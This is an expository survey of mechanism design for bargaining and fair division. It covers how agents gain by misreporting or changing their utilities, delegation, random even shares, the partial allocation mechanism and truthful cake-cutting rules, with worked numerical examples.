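Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied two bargainers who choose which utility functions to report. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises their result that if agents may report only concave functions, each agent's dominant strategy is to declare the least concave one. For a single good, this function is a straight line.

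The reason is again percentage gains. At a share x, a little more of the good raises an agent's reported utility u at the proportional rate u′(x)/u(x), where u′ is the slope of u. The Nash solution divides the good so that the two agents' rates are equal. The rate is 1/x for a straight line through zero and 1/(2x) for √x, and no concave function that starts at zero has a rate above 1/x. Reporting a straight line therefore gets the agent at least as large a share as reporting any other such function, whatever its rival reports.

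An agent that is willing to lie will report a straight-line utility function whatever its real attitude to risk, so it gains nothing by changing that attitude, as the result for games with dominant strategies implies. If both agents report straight lines, each gets half the good. Applying the revelation principle to this game therefore gives a truthful rule that divides the good equally whatever the agents report. A real change of values helps only an agent that would otherwise have reported its aversion to risk honestly.

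### When both sides distort

If both agents in the flour example have the utility √x, each gets half by reporting honestly. If both become indifferent to risk, each still gets half, and any effort they put into changing is wasted. If only one is averse to risk, the other loses its advantage when both distort their utilities. The rival in the original example could not report a less concave function, so its share fell from 2/3 to 1/2.

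These results depend on the ban on convex reports, which claim that each extra unit is worth more than the last. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, removes the ban and uses a coin toss to decide who gets everything when the reported utilities don't give the usual outward-curving set of possible agreements. No dominant strategy remains. Any efficient division can be an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own) as long as both agents like it at least as much as the coin toss. With utilities of √x and 1 − x, that includes every division giving the first agent between 1/4 and 1/2. Gómez also finds that moving first helps, because an agent that can commit to a report can choose the division. In this example, the first agent, which is risk-averse, would get 1/2 if it moved first and 1/4 if its rival did.

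With several goods, agents can also misreport which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considers two agents who report concave utility functions and propose ways to break ties. He shows that any constrained equal-income competitive allocation, computed from the true utilities, is an equilibrium. In such an allocation, each good has a price and both agents have the same budget. Each agent buys the bundle it likes best among those that it can afford and that contain no more of any good than exists. The prices are set so that the agents' combined purchases fit the supply.

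In the two-region example, suppose all of A costs 0.99, all of B costs 0.01, and each agent has a budget of 0.5. The first agent likes A and B equally, so it buys all of B for 0.01 and spends the remaining 0.49 on 49.5 per cent of A. The second agent spends its whole budget on the other 50.5 per cent of A. This is the same division that the first agent obtained by coming to value A at 0.99.

If ties go to this division, both agents reporting the prices as their valuations, 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, is an equilibrium. The rule is proportional, so each agent gets a share worth at least 0.5 by its own reported valuation. Neither agent can therefore get a share costing more than 0.5 at these prices, and each already has its favourite among the shares that cost no more than that. The same argument works for any positive prices at which A costs at least as much as B. Equal prices give the honest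 division, worth 0.5 to the first agent and 1 to the second. As B becomes cheaper, the division approaches one worth 0.75 to the first agent and 0.5 to the second. When both agents misreport, the result can therefore be almost anywhere between the honest division and the best one that the first agent could have won by misreporting alone.

Kıbrıs notes that this setting has no dominant strategies and that manipulation can lead to outcomes that are not Pareto optimal. He extends the equilibrium result to more than two agents. He also proves a converse for equilibria in which everyone reports a linear utility, provided every agent prefers having some of each good to having none of one of them. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proves that competitive allocations are also equilibria under a rule that scales each agent's utility from 0 to 1 and maximises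 the sum.

If both agents change their values, both may also end up worse off. Suppose one agent values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and the other values A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. If neither changes its values, maximum Nash welfare gives each its favourite region, worth 0.6. If only the first agent changes, and comes to value A at 0.41 and B at 0.59, it gets A and 15 per cent of B, worth 0.66 by its original values, while the other agent's share falls to 0.51. But if the second agent also changes, and comes to value A at 0.59 and B at 0.41, the rule gives B to the first agent and A to the second. Each share is then worth only 0.4 by its owner's original values.

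For homogeneous goods, *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) bounds the loss from strategic reporting. The highest possible Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean of true values, is never more than twice the lowest in any equilibrium where all agents report strategically, and in some cases it is about 1.445 times as large. In the two-region example, the geometric mean is about 0.71 for the honest division and about 0.61 for the division that gives the first agent 49.5 per cent of A, a factor of about 1.15.

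### Choosing a delegate

An agent that doesn't want to change its own values can appoint a delegate who already has values that help in bargaining. In *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, Jones lets both sides do this before their delegates bargain. In his leading case, both sides appoint delegates whose tastes differ from their own, unless the two sides have identical tastes. One side may gain while the other loses, but often both lose. They can't both gain, because the Nash solution they would reach by bargaining honestly in person is already Pareto optimal.

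Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, applies the idea to two nations. Each divides one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both nations, such as lower carbon emissions. A citizen with taste θ for the private good wants her nation to spend 1 − θ on the public good. In each nation, a principal, whom one can think of as the decisive voter, chooses a citizen as the delegate who negotiates. The delegates earn a flat wage, so they care about the outcome only as citizens.

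If the talks fail, either the principals or the delegates decide what each nation spends. Segendorff gives figures for two principals who both have θ = 0.2.

| Arrangement | Delegate's taste θ | Each nation's spending on the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | none appointed | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | none appointed | 0.90 | 1.340 |
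| Delegates negotiate, principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Delegates negotiate and decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

Without an agreement, each nation spends too little on the public good because it ignores the benefit to the other. Negotiation corrects this, but delegates undo part of the correction. Each principal gains from appointing a delegate who cares little about the public good, particularly if he would control the nation's spending after a breakdown, because the other nation's delegate fears that outcome and concedes more. When both principals do this, both end up worse off in the last row than with no agreement. When Segendorff lets the principals choose how much power to delegate, they give their delegates full power.

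These delegates have more concave utility functions than their principals, the opposite of what Crawford and Varian's result would recommend. Segendorff explains that concavity still weakens a bargainer, but the delegates' stronger threat outweighs this effect. Delegates have no such threat in Crawford and Varian's setting, because a breakdown leaves both sides with nothing, whatever the delegates want.

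A principal can also shape a delegate's interests through pay. In Kirstein (2009), in *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining*, one side of a negotiation over a dollar offers a delegate a fraction α of whatever he wins and a bonus β if the talks fail. The other side gets nothing if they fail. If the delegate wins φ, he earns αφ, so the Nash solution maximises (αφ − β)(1 − φ), which gives

φ = (α + β) / 2α.

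With no bonus, the delegate wins half the dollar, as the principal would if she also got nothing from a breakdown. With a fraction of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.1, he wins 0.75, and the principal keeps 0.6 after paying him. A smaller fraction or a larger bonus increases the share he wins because he has less to gain from a deal, but the bonus must not exceed the fraction or he would prefer the talks to fail. If he could earn 0.1 elsewhere, the best contract sets both the fraction and the bonus at 0.1, so he wins the entire dollar and the principal keeps 0.9.

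Kirstein (2024), in *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining*, finds that the optimal contract is unique and does not depend on the delegate's bargaining skill. Under this contract, neither the delegate nor the other side gains anything by agreeing, so in practice a cautious principal might offer a slightly smaller bonus. The other side must also be able to see the contract, or it has no reason to concede. Kirstein suggests that his result may help explain why estate agents earn a commission of only about 6 per cent, although a larger one would give them more reason to hold out for a high price.

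Only one side hires a delegate in the 2009 model. Chatterjee and Saha (2013) let both sides delegate in a model of a monopoly whose only input is labour, and find that delegating is a dominant strategy for each. A side that gains bargaining power may end up with less, because its weaker opponent responds by giving its own delegate more aggressive incentives.

Delegates may also misunderstand what their principals want. In *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (Burtraw, 1993), principals communicate their instructions imperfectly, and the delegates sometimes fail to agree and must use a procedure such as arbitration. The Nash solution's sensitivity to risk attitudes weakens but does not disappear. As misunderstandings become rarer, the equilibrium approaches a single one of the many that exist when instructions are perfectly clear.

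## Random even shares and withheld resources

Under maximum Nash welfare, an agent can gain from some changes to its values. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) note in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* that without money, no truthful rule can reproduce its divisions, even for two agents and two goods. Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, cites Zhou's broader 1990 result that no rule can be truthful, fair and Pareto optimal at once. A fair and truthful rule must therefore waste something. One such rule gives every agent an even share and passes up trades that would help everybody. Another starts from maximum Nash welfare and throws away part of what each agent would have received.

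### A random even division

Under the rule that infers the regions of the cake from the reports, the second agent could get all of A by claiming to value the whole cake evenly. Tossing a coin to decide who gets which piece removes this gain. After the false claim, the rule still cuts the cake into A and B, but the second agent is equally likely to receive A, worth 1 to it, or B, worth nothing, so its expected value is 0.5. An honest report guarantees it half of A, which is also worth 0.5.

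Mossel and Tamuz (2010), in *Truthful Fair Division*, give the general rule, which Chen and colleagues found independently.

1. Each of the n agents reports a valuation.
2. The rule finds a perfect partition, which consists of n pieces C₁, …, Cₙ that are each worth exactly 1/n by every agent's report.
3. It hands out the pieces at random, with every possible assignment equally likely.

Take an agent with original valuation V that sends any report at all. It has a 1/n chance of getting each piece, so by V it can expect

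(1/n)V(C₁) + … + (1/n)V(Cₙ) = (1/n)V(whole cake) = 1/n.

An agent's report affects where the cuts fall, but the pieces always add up to the whole cake, so their average value stays the same. An agent that adopts new values and reports them can therefore still expect exactly 1/n of the cake's value, measured by its original values.

A much cruder rule, giving the entire cake to one agent chosen at random, would pass the same test. The perfect partition also makes the outcome fair after the draw. An honest agent values every piece at 1/n, so it gets a proportional share and envies nobody, no matter who gets which piece or what the other agents reported.

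A perfect partition always exists, by a theorem of Neyman. Mossel and Tamuz recount an old puzzle about a village on the Nile, where the value of each field depends on the height of the year's flood. The problem is to divide the land among k residents so that each share is worth 1/k of the total at every height. Neyman proved that this is possible for any finite number of heights. His theorem also applies to cakes, with each agent's valuation in place of a height.

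If every density is constant on each of finitely many stretches, the rule can cut each stretch into n equal lengths and put one in each piece. Chen and colleagues also construct perfect partitions for densities that rise or fall in straight lines. For valuations in general, Neyman's theorem shows that such a partition exists but doesn't give a way to find it. In *Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2011), Ianovski calls rules with no known computable version "non-constructive".

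Even shares can also be awkward when the resource consists of separate objects, such as houses. Segal-Halevi shows that a perfect partition among n agents needs at most n(n − 1) sharings, and that some cases need this many. An object with three owners counts as two sharings. Two siblings dividing ten houses would therefore have to share at most two of them. If the objects cannot be shared but are numerous and small, Mossel and Tamuz group those with identical reported values, divide each group evenly and assign the leftovers at random. An agent then gets the same expected value whatever it reports, and an honest agent is certain to get almost that much.

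### Expecting more than an even share

In the two-region example, the random even division gives the second agent half of B, which it doesn't want. Dubins and Spanier proved that if at least two agents have different valuations, some division gives everyone more than 1/n. Mossel and Tamuz use this result in a second rule.

The rule draws a complete division at random, including who gets which piece, from a distribution fixed before anyone reports. If every agent's reported value for its own piece is above 1/n, the rule keeps the division. Otherwise it uses the random even division. An agent can therefore veto the draw through its report, which also affects the cuts if the rule uses the random even division.

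Suppose the draw gives the first agent B and a quarter of A, and gives the second agent the rest of A. By their original values, these shares are worth 0.625 and 0.75, so two honest agents let the division stand. If the first agent has come to value A at 0.99 and B at 0.01, it values its share at only about 0.26. By reporting these new values, it blocks the division and gets an even share worth 0.5.

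A change of values can also lead an agent to accept a draw it should block. Suppose the draw gives the first agent 60 per cent of B and the second agent everything else. An honest first agent values its share at 0.3 and blocks the draw. If it now values B at 0.9, it values the same share at 0.54 and accepts the draw, although an even share would have been worth more by its original values. An agent that reports honestly blocks a draw exactly when its own piece is worth no more than 1/n to it, so no change of values can improve on honest reporting.

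For honest agents with different valuations, the expected worth is strictly above 1/n, though it may be only slightly above. Mossel and Tamuz give a positive probability to every division whose cuts fall at rational numbers, so the rule has some chance of drawing a division that everyone accepts, but that chance could be very small.

They also prove that the rule needs randomness. Suppose a deterministic rule gives every agent exactly 1/n when all the reports agree, and more than 1/n otherwise. Let all n agents report the same valuation, and call the first agent's share C₁. Now suppose the first agent actually values only C₁. It could get all of C₁ by reporting its rivals' valuation, or by adopting that valuation, so a truthful rule would have to give it all of C₁ for an honest report too. But what remains is worth only (n − 1)/n to the rivals, so all n − 1 of them can't get more than 1/n,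 and the rule can't be truthful.

### Attitudes to risk

These random rules are truthful in expectation, which means no report gives an agent a higher expected worth than the truth does. This is weaker than strategyproofness, because a false report can still beat the truth in a particular draw. In the coin-toss example, the second agent gains from its false claim whenever the toss gives it A.

Expected worth is a good guide to an agent's preferences only if the agent is risk-neutral. Suppose the second agent judges a share worth x by √x, as a cautious agent might. Half of A for certain gives it √0.5, or about 0.71, while the toss between A and B gives it an average of 0.5, so honesty is better. An agent that enjoys risk might judge the share by x². The certain half then gives it 0.25 and the toss 0.5, so this agent gains by coming to value the whole cake evenly.

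Under the random even division, a cautious agent has an extra reason to keep its values because, as Mossel and Tamuz point out, honesty reduces the variance of its share to zero. Their second rule also protects cautious agents. In each draw, an honest agent gets either an accepted share above 1/n or a guaranteed 1/n. A false report can only replace these with a worse share or a gamble that averages 1/n.

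Other rules that are truthful in expectation may not be truthful for cautious agents. *Prior-independent Auctions for Risk-averse Agents* (2013) makes this point about bidders. Suppose a division rule gives each agent half of region A and half of region B, unless the first agent reports valuing the regions equally, in which case a coin toss decides who gets the whole cake. Each agent expects 0.5 whatever either of them reports, so the rule is truthful in expectation. But a cautious first agent that values the regions equally has to gamble on getting everything or nothing. If its values change so that it prefers A very slightly, it gets half of each region for certain, which it would have preferred even before the change.

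A stricter standard, universal truthfulness, requires the rule to pick at random among deterministic rules that are each strategyproof. Honesty is then best whichever rule is picked, so attitudes to risk don't matter. Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, argue that auctions seldom need to meet this standard, because the organiser can insure the bidders. Suppose an honest bidder has an even chance of gaining 40 or nothing. The organiser can charge the bidder an extra 20 in the first case and pay it 20 in the second, so it gains 20 either way. The organiser calculates these payments from the reported valuation, so a bidder who lies doesn't gain more on average and may still bear some risk. Cautious bidders therefore do best to be honest, though bidders who like risk may not. Cake cutting has no money to pay for insurance, but the random even division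 gives honest agents the same certainty because they value every piece equally.

### Withholding part of each share

Cole and colleagues take another approach, the partial allocation mechanism, which works with goods or regions that the rule fixes in advance.

1. Compute the maximum Nash welfare division from the reports.
2. For each agent, compute the maximum Nash welfare division of the whole resource among the others, as if that agent were absent.
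3. Let each agent keep a fraction f of everything it received in the first step, and discard the rest.

For each agent, the fraction is

f = (product of the others' utilities with the agent present) / (product of the others' utilities with it absent).

The rule calculates all these utilities from the reports. The fraction can't be greater than 1, because without the agent the others could still have received the same shares. An agent keeps its whole share if it takes nothing the others want, and loses more of it the more its presence reduces the others' utilities.

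To see why honesty is optimal, take an agent with original valuation V and suppose that the first step gives it the share S. Let P be the product of the others' reported utilities in that division, and P₀ the product with the agent absent. By its original values, the agent ends up with

f × V(S) = V(S) × P / P₀.

The agent's report has no effect on P₀. The rest, V(S) × P, is the product that the rule maximises if the agent reports V. If the agent comes to hold W and reports it, the rule maximises W(S) × P instead, and the resulting division can't give a higher V(S) × P than reporting V would have. The charge therefore gives the agent an interest in maximising the same product that the rule maximises for an honest report.

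Cole and colleagues compare the discarded part to a payment. When rivals are fixed, the agent's menu contains every possible share, each paired with the part that would be discarded, and an agent who reports honestly gets the best combination. Like the discarded part, the price in a second-price auction reflects how much the other bidders lose because the winner takes part.

In the two-region example, maximum Nash welfare gives B to the first agent and A to the second if both are honest. The second agent's share is worth 1 to it with or without the first agent, so the first keeps all of B, which it values at 0.5. Without the second agent, the first would get the whole cake, which it values at 1 instead of 0.5. The second agent therefore keeps only half of A, and the rule discards the other half.

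If the first agent comes to value A at 0.99 and B at 0.01, the first step gives it B and 49.5 per cent of A. Under plain maximum Nash welfare, this same division gained it almost a quarter of the cake. Here, the first agent keeps only 50.5 per cent of what the first step gave it, because its presence now reduces the second agent's utility from 1 to 0.505. By the first agent's original values, what it keeps is worth 0.505 × 0.747, or about 0.38.

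| New value of A | Worth of share before the charge | Fraction kept | Worth of what it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.583 | 0.833 | 0.486 |
| 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 0.9 | 0.722 | 0.556 | 0.401 |
| 0.99 | 0.747 | 0.505 | 0.378 |

All the worths in the table use the agent's original values. As the agent's new value for A rises, the first step gives it more, but the charge grows faster.

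### What the charge costs honest agents

The partial allocation mechanism lets each agent keep at least 1/e, or about 36.8 per cent, of its utility under maximum Nash welfare, however much its presence reduces the others' utilities. Cole and colleagues prove this using the fact that, in any move away from the maximum Nash welfare division, the agents' percentage changes in utility add up to zero or less. Removing one agent and sharing everything among the others is such a move. The removed agent loses 100 per cent of its utility, so the others' percentage gains can add up to at most 100.

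The charge is heaviest when those gains are equal, at 1/(n − 1) for each of the n − 1 others. The agent then keeps

f = 1 / (1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

This is 1/2 for two agents, 4/9 for three and about 0.39 for ten, and it approaches 1/e as the number of agents grows.

The worst case occurs when everybody wants the same thing. If two agents divide a sack of flour and value it in proportion to weight, maximum Nash welfare gives each half, and the mechanism then withholds half of each share, leaving each agent with a quarter. Half the flour is discarded to remove an incentive that an equal split would not have created. The result is envy-free, as Cole and colleagues prove for all additive valuations, but it is not proportional. If each agent wants a different region, no agent's presence reduces what the others can get, so all of them keep everything they want. An even division would leave each of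 ten such agents with only a tenth of its region.

Segal-Halevi describes a two-agent rule by Cole and colleagues that runs both an even division and partial allocation, then returns whichever result has the higher total utility. It remains truthful and guarantees at least two-thirds of the highest possible total. The two-region example meets that bound exactly, because both rules give each agent 0.5, a total of 1, while giving B to the first agent and A to the second would total 1.5.

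Every truthful rule causes a sizeable loss in some cases. Cole and colleagues show this with agents who each put about half their value on a different favourite item and spread the rest evenly over a very large number of other items. With two agents, maximum Nash welfare gives each agent its favourite and half of the other items, worth about 3/4 of the total to that agent. No division gives both agents more.

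Now suppose one of them comes to value all the items equally. Maximum Nash welfare would give it nearly everything except its rival's favourite. A rule that guarantees a fraction ρ of this must give the agent about ρ of the items on average. Since the agent now reports the same value for every item, the example can be set up so that it gets at least ρ of its old favourite. By its original values, its allocation is then worth about ρ of the total. A truthful rule must give the agent at least that much when it reports those original values, and the same goes for its rival, so ρ can't exceed 3/4. With n agents the limit is (n + 1)/2n, which falls towards 1/2 as n grows. Partial allocation guarantees 1/2 for two agents and 1/e for many, so a better truthful rule may still exist.

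When many agents compete for few goods, Cole and colleagues can do much better with another truthful rule, Strong Demand Matching, which gives each agent part of a single good. Their example is the privatisation of Czechoslovak state firms in the early 1990s, when more than 90 per cent of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 companies. Suppose every agent had a budget of 1. If every good's market-clearing price would then be at least 10, the rule gives each agent at least 10/11 of the utility it would get from the allocation that maximises Nash welfare.

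The agents also must not get the discarded resources later. Suppose the two agents in the two-region example know they will later split evenly whatever the rule discards. An honest first agent then ends up with B and a quarter of A, worth 0.625. If it first comes to value A at 2/3 and B at 1/3, its final share is worth about 0.641 by its original values. To prevent this gain, the rule would have to destroy the discarded resources or give them to an outsider. Segal-Halevi compares the charge to making each agent share every object with somebody like the government or the public.

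### When the reports set the boundaries

Partial allocation is no longer truthful when the cake's regions depend on the agents' reports. For two agents, an example from Bei and colleagues amounts to dividing a strip of land 2 kilometres long. The first agent wants only the stretch from 0.5 to 1 kilometre, and the second values the whole strip evenly. Suppose that when the rule discards part of a stretch, it discards the left end.

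If both agents are honest, the first step gives the first agent the stretch it wants. The first agent's presence reduces the second agent's land from 2 kilometres to 1.5, so the first agent keeps three-quarters of its stretch, worth 0.75. If the first agent comes to want everything from 0 to 1 equally, the first step gives it that whole kilometre. The rule then discards the left half, which the agent did not originally want, so the agent keeps all of its original stretch, worth 1 by its original values.

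With more agents, this kind of gain can increase a share's value by a factor of close to 1.44. Bei and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed e, about 2.72, but leave open the exact limit between these two values. They restore truthfulness in expectation by choosing at random which part to discard, so that every point in an agent's assigned share is equally likely to be kept. In the example, the changed agent keeps a random half of its kilometre, worth 0.5 on average by its original values, but would still get 0.75 by being honest.

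Withholding less of each share also reduces the waste. If the rule raises each fraction f that an agent keeps to a power c between 0 and 1, an agent can multiply the worth of its share by at most 2¹⁻ᶜ by changing its values, and it keeps at least e⁻ᶜ of its maximum Nash welfare utility. Setting c to 0 gives maximum Nash welfare, and setting it to 1 restores the full withholding. With c at 0.5 and fixed regions, the second agent in the two-region example keeps 71 per cent of A instead of half when both agents are honest. However, the first agent can then gain a little by changing its values. Its best choice is to value A at 0.75, which raises the worth of its share by its original values from 0.5 to about 0.54.

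### Caring about a rival's share

Cole and colleagues assume that each agent cares only about the share it receives. Their proof depends on this assumption because an agent's report also affects how much its rivals keep.

Suppose that the first agent in the two-region example comes to value only B. It still gets all of B, worth 0.5 by its original values. The rule had withheld part of the second agent's share based on how much more utility the first agent would have had if the second were absent. The first agent now reports a utility of 1 from B alone, the same as it would report from the whole cake, so the second agent keeps all of A and its utility rises from 0.5 to 1.

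An agent that cares only about its own share is indifferent to this change. But if it cares even slightly about its rival, it gains by its original preferences, because the rival does better without making the agent worse off. It could get the same result by falsely reporting that it wants only B, because the rule is not strategyproof for agents who care about each other's shares.

Spite gives an agent a reason to change its values in the other direction. If the first agent comes to value A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, its own share falls from 0.5 to about 0.486, but the second agent's falls from 0.5 to about 0.417. Suppose the first agent originally counts a quarter of any loss to its rival as a gain to itself. It loses 0.014 directly and gains 0.021 from the rival's loss, so it benefits overall. Any amount of spite makes some change worthwhile in this example, because a small change in the agent's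 values reduces its own share far less than the rival's.

Under the random even division, by contrast, an honest rival gets a share it values at exactly 1/n whatever the agent reports, so the agent can neither help nor harm it. The version that allows larger shares restores that influence, because the agent can veto a draw. An agent that cares about its rival might come to accept slightly less than an even share so that its rival gets much more, and a spiteful agent might come to block a draw that would have benefited them both.

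## A truthful rule for simple valuations, and where it stops

Zhou's theorem, that no rule can be truthful, fair and Pareto optimal at once, applies when agents may hold a wide range of valuations. But if every agent simply wants some parts of the cake and not others, one rule has all three properties.

A valuation is piecewise uniform if the agent wants certain regions, all equally per unit of length, and nothing else. If U is the region the agent wants, a share X is worth the fraction of U that it contains:

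V(X) = length of X ∩ U / length of U,

where X ∩ U is the part of X that lies inside U. To report such a valuation, an agent only has to name the region it wants. Both agents in the two-region example qualify, since the first wants A and B and the second wants only A.

### Serving the tightest group first

Chen and colleagues give a deterministic rule for these valuations.

1. For every group of agents, measure the total length of remaining cake that at least one member wants, and divide it by the number of members.
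2. Choose the group with the smallest average. Give each member that length of cake, all of it from the region that member wants.
3. Remove these agents and everything that any of them wanted, and repeat with the rest.

Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth share a server for ten hours. Ines wants only the first hour, Omar the first five and Ruth the first eight. A group's average is the number of hours that at least one member wants, divided by the number of members. The average is 1 for Ines alone, 2.5 for Ines and Omar, and about 2.67 for all three. No group has a lower average than Ines alone, so she gets her hour. Of the remaining hours, Omar wants four and Ruth wants seven, including Omar's four. Together they average 3.5, which is less than either does alone, so each gets 3.5 hours. Omar's share comes from the second through fifth hours, and Ruth gets what is left up to the end of the eighth.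 The rule discards the last two hours, which nobody wants.

The chosen group can always split its region in this way. A split could fail only if some members together wanted too little to fill their shares, but then those members would have had a smaller average by themselves, and the rule would have chosen them first. Chen and colleagues prove this with a theorem about network flows, which also lets a computer find the right group without checking every possible one.

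The averages never fall from one round to the next. If the second group had a smaller average than the first, the two groups combined would also have had a smaller average than the first, and the rule would have chosen the combined group. This makes the division envy-free. An agent doesn't envy anyone in its own round or an earlier one, because they got no more length than it did, and it doesn't envy anyone in a later round, because by then nothing it wanted was left. Every stretch that somebody wants also goes to an agent who wants it, so for these valuations the division is Pareto optimal and, since it is envy-free, proportional.

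### Wanting more and wanting less

Omar's 3.5 hours are worth 0.7 to him. He might try to do better by coming to want more hours, or fewer.

| Omar comes to want | Hours he gets | Hours he originally wanted among them | Worth by original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first five hours (no change) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| The first three hours | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| All ten hours | 4.5 | at most 2.5 | at most 0.5 |

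If Omar wants only the first three hours, he gets the two that Ines has not taken. If he wants all ten, he and Ruth get 4.5 hours each. Ruth still wants nothing after the eighth hour, so her 4.5 hours come from the seven left before then. Omar gets the other 2.5, plus the last two hours, which were useless to him before the change.

The same subtraction works in general. Suppose an honest agent belongs to a group of m agents who each get a length a, so that the group's region has length ma. If the agent comes to want extra land, and this raises everyone's length to a + d, the m − 1 others still take all of theirs from the original region. The agent can therefore get at most

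ma − (m − 1)(a + d) = a − (m − 1)d

of the land it originally wanted, which is no more than a.

Changing an agent's values might also change the order in which the rule serves the agents. An agent can enter an earlier round only by bringing some group's average down to that round's smallest average or below. It then gets at most that smallest average, and it would have got at least as much by waiting. An agent in the first group might instead try to get more than the group's average, a, by breaking the group up. This could help only if the rule now starts with an average of at least a. But then the other members still take at least a each from the group's original region, which leaves the agent with at most a.

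### The two regions again

In the two-region example, the second agent alone has an average of 0.5, and so do the two agents together. Whichever group the rule chooses, the second agent gets A and the first gets B. Chen and colleagues show that for two agents their rule is equivalent to halving every region and then letting the agents trade equal lengths. Here the second agent trades its half of B for the first agent's half of A. The first agent values the two halves equally, so its share is still worth 0.5 to it.

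| The first agent comes to want | Share received | Worth by original values | Worth by new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (no change) | All of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and half of B | Half of B and a quarter of A | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Only A | Half of A | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B and half of A | All of B | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Only B | All of B | 0.5 | 1 |

If the agent stops wanting part of B, it gets extra land in A half the size of that part. If it comes to want only A, the two agents want the same thing and have nothing to trade, so each keeps half of A. The first agent's half is worth 0.25 by its original values. If it comes to want only B, it gets the same land as before but values it more.

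### Discarding what nobody wants

If the first agent comes to want only A, it loses, because the rule then discards B. If the rule instead gave B to the agent because nobody else wants it, the agent would have half of A and all of B, worth 0.75 by its original values. It would have gained a quarter of the cake by no longer wanting B, because B would no longer count against its claim to A.

Splitting the unwanted land evenly can leave the same problem. An example from Chen and colleagues amounts to a strip of land 10 kilometres long. The first agent wants the first 6 kilometres, and the second wants the first 2. The rule gives the left half of any unwanted land to the first agent. If both are honest, the first agent gets the stretch from 2 to 6 kilometres, worth about 0.67 to it, and some unwanted land. If it comes to want only the first 2 kilometres, it gets half of those. The land from 2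 to 10 kilometres is then unwanted, so the first agent also gets the left half of that, which is the stretch from 2 to 6. Its share is now worth 0.83 by its original values. Giving the left half to the second agent instead would create the same opportunity for that agent.

Bei and colleagues, in their work on division without discarding, solve the problem for two agents. The agents start at opposite ends of the cake and eat toward each other at the same speed, jumping over anything they don't want. If one runs out of cake it wants, the other carries on. When they meet, each also gets whatever the other jumped over. An agent that comes to want extra cake therefore wastes time eating it. An agent that stops wanting a stretch jumps over it and loses it to its rival, and in the time saved it can eat no more than an equal length elsewhere.

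In the two-region example, the result depends on where each agent starts. If the first agent starts on the left, both agents eat A from opposite sides and meet in the middle. The first agent also receives B, which its rival jumped over, for a total of 0.75. Changing to want only A would leave its share the same, and changing to want only B would reduce it to 0.5. If the first agent starts on the right, it eats B while its rival eats A, so it gets 0.5 by being honest. Changing to want only A would then leave it with half of A, worth 0.25, because B would go to its rival.

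The choice of starting end is worth 0.25 to the first agent, but the agent gains nothing by changing its values. Bei and colleagues prove that some unequal treatment is unavoidable when a rule for two agents must hand out the whole cake. Such a rule cannot be truthful and envy-free and also give the agents the same worths when they swap valuations. Their proof starts with two agents who want the same stretch. The rule must give one of them the unwanted piece just beyond it. If that agent comes to want that piece too, a truthful rule must still give it to the agent, who could otherwise get it back by ceasing to want it. The result no longer holds if the rule may discard cake. For more than two agents, their truthful rule without discarding covers only agents who each want a single stretch starting at the left end.

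### The valuations a rule accepts

*When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025) notes that the rule of Chen and colleagues is equivalent to maximum Nash welfare for piecewise uniform valuations. This may seem odd, because the first agent gained almost a quarter of the cake under maximum Nash welfare by changing its values to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B.

In *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*, Aziz and Ye (2013) reach the same divisions through a market with equal budgets. If each person in the server example has a budget of 1, the first hour costs 1 and each later hour that somebody wants costs about 0.29. Ines spends her whole budget on the first hour, while Omar and Ruth each buy 3.5 of the cheaper hours.

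The first agent gained because it wanted B only slightly, which no piecewise uniform valuation allows. Under such a valuation, the agent wants any stretch of B either as much as it wants A, so the stretch counts in full, or not at all, so the agent doesn't get it.

Aziz and Ye also apply their market rule to piecewise constant valuations, where an agent can value each of finitely many stretches at a different rate per unit of length. The rule is still envy-free and Pareto optimal for these valuations, but it is no longer truthful.

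The gain depends on which reports the rule accepts, even if agents can come to hold any valuation. Suppose the first agent comes to value A at 0.99 and B at 0.01 but can still only name a region. By its new values, its best choice is to name A alone. It then gets half of A, worth 0.25 by its original values. *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (Salman, Tassa and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the rule that enforces this restriction in software. Each agent splits its report into fragments that individually reveal nothing, and the computation runs on the fragments, so no agent has to disclose what it wants. Integrity checks block any report that is not piecewise uniform.

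The restriction is unfair to agents with more complicated valuations. Suppose an agent values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and its only rival wants just A. If the agent names both regions, it gets B, and it can't do better by naming any other region. B is worth 0.4 to it, which is less than its proportional share of 0.5. To treat such an agent fairly, a rule has to accept more detailed reports.

### No truthful proportional rule for piecewise constant valuations

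Chen and colleagues left open whether a deterministic rule could be truthful and fair for piecewise constant valuations. The first answers ruled out particular kinds of rule. Aziz and Ye showed that no deterministic rule could be truthful, proportional and Pareto optimal. Menon and Larson (2017), in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting*, considered non-wasteful rules, which give every stretch that somebody wants to an agent who wants it. Their bound implies that if such a rule is proportional for two agents, it cannot cap the gain from a false report or a change of values at any figure below a sixth of the cake's value.

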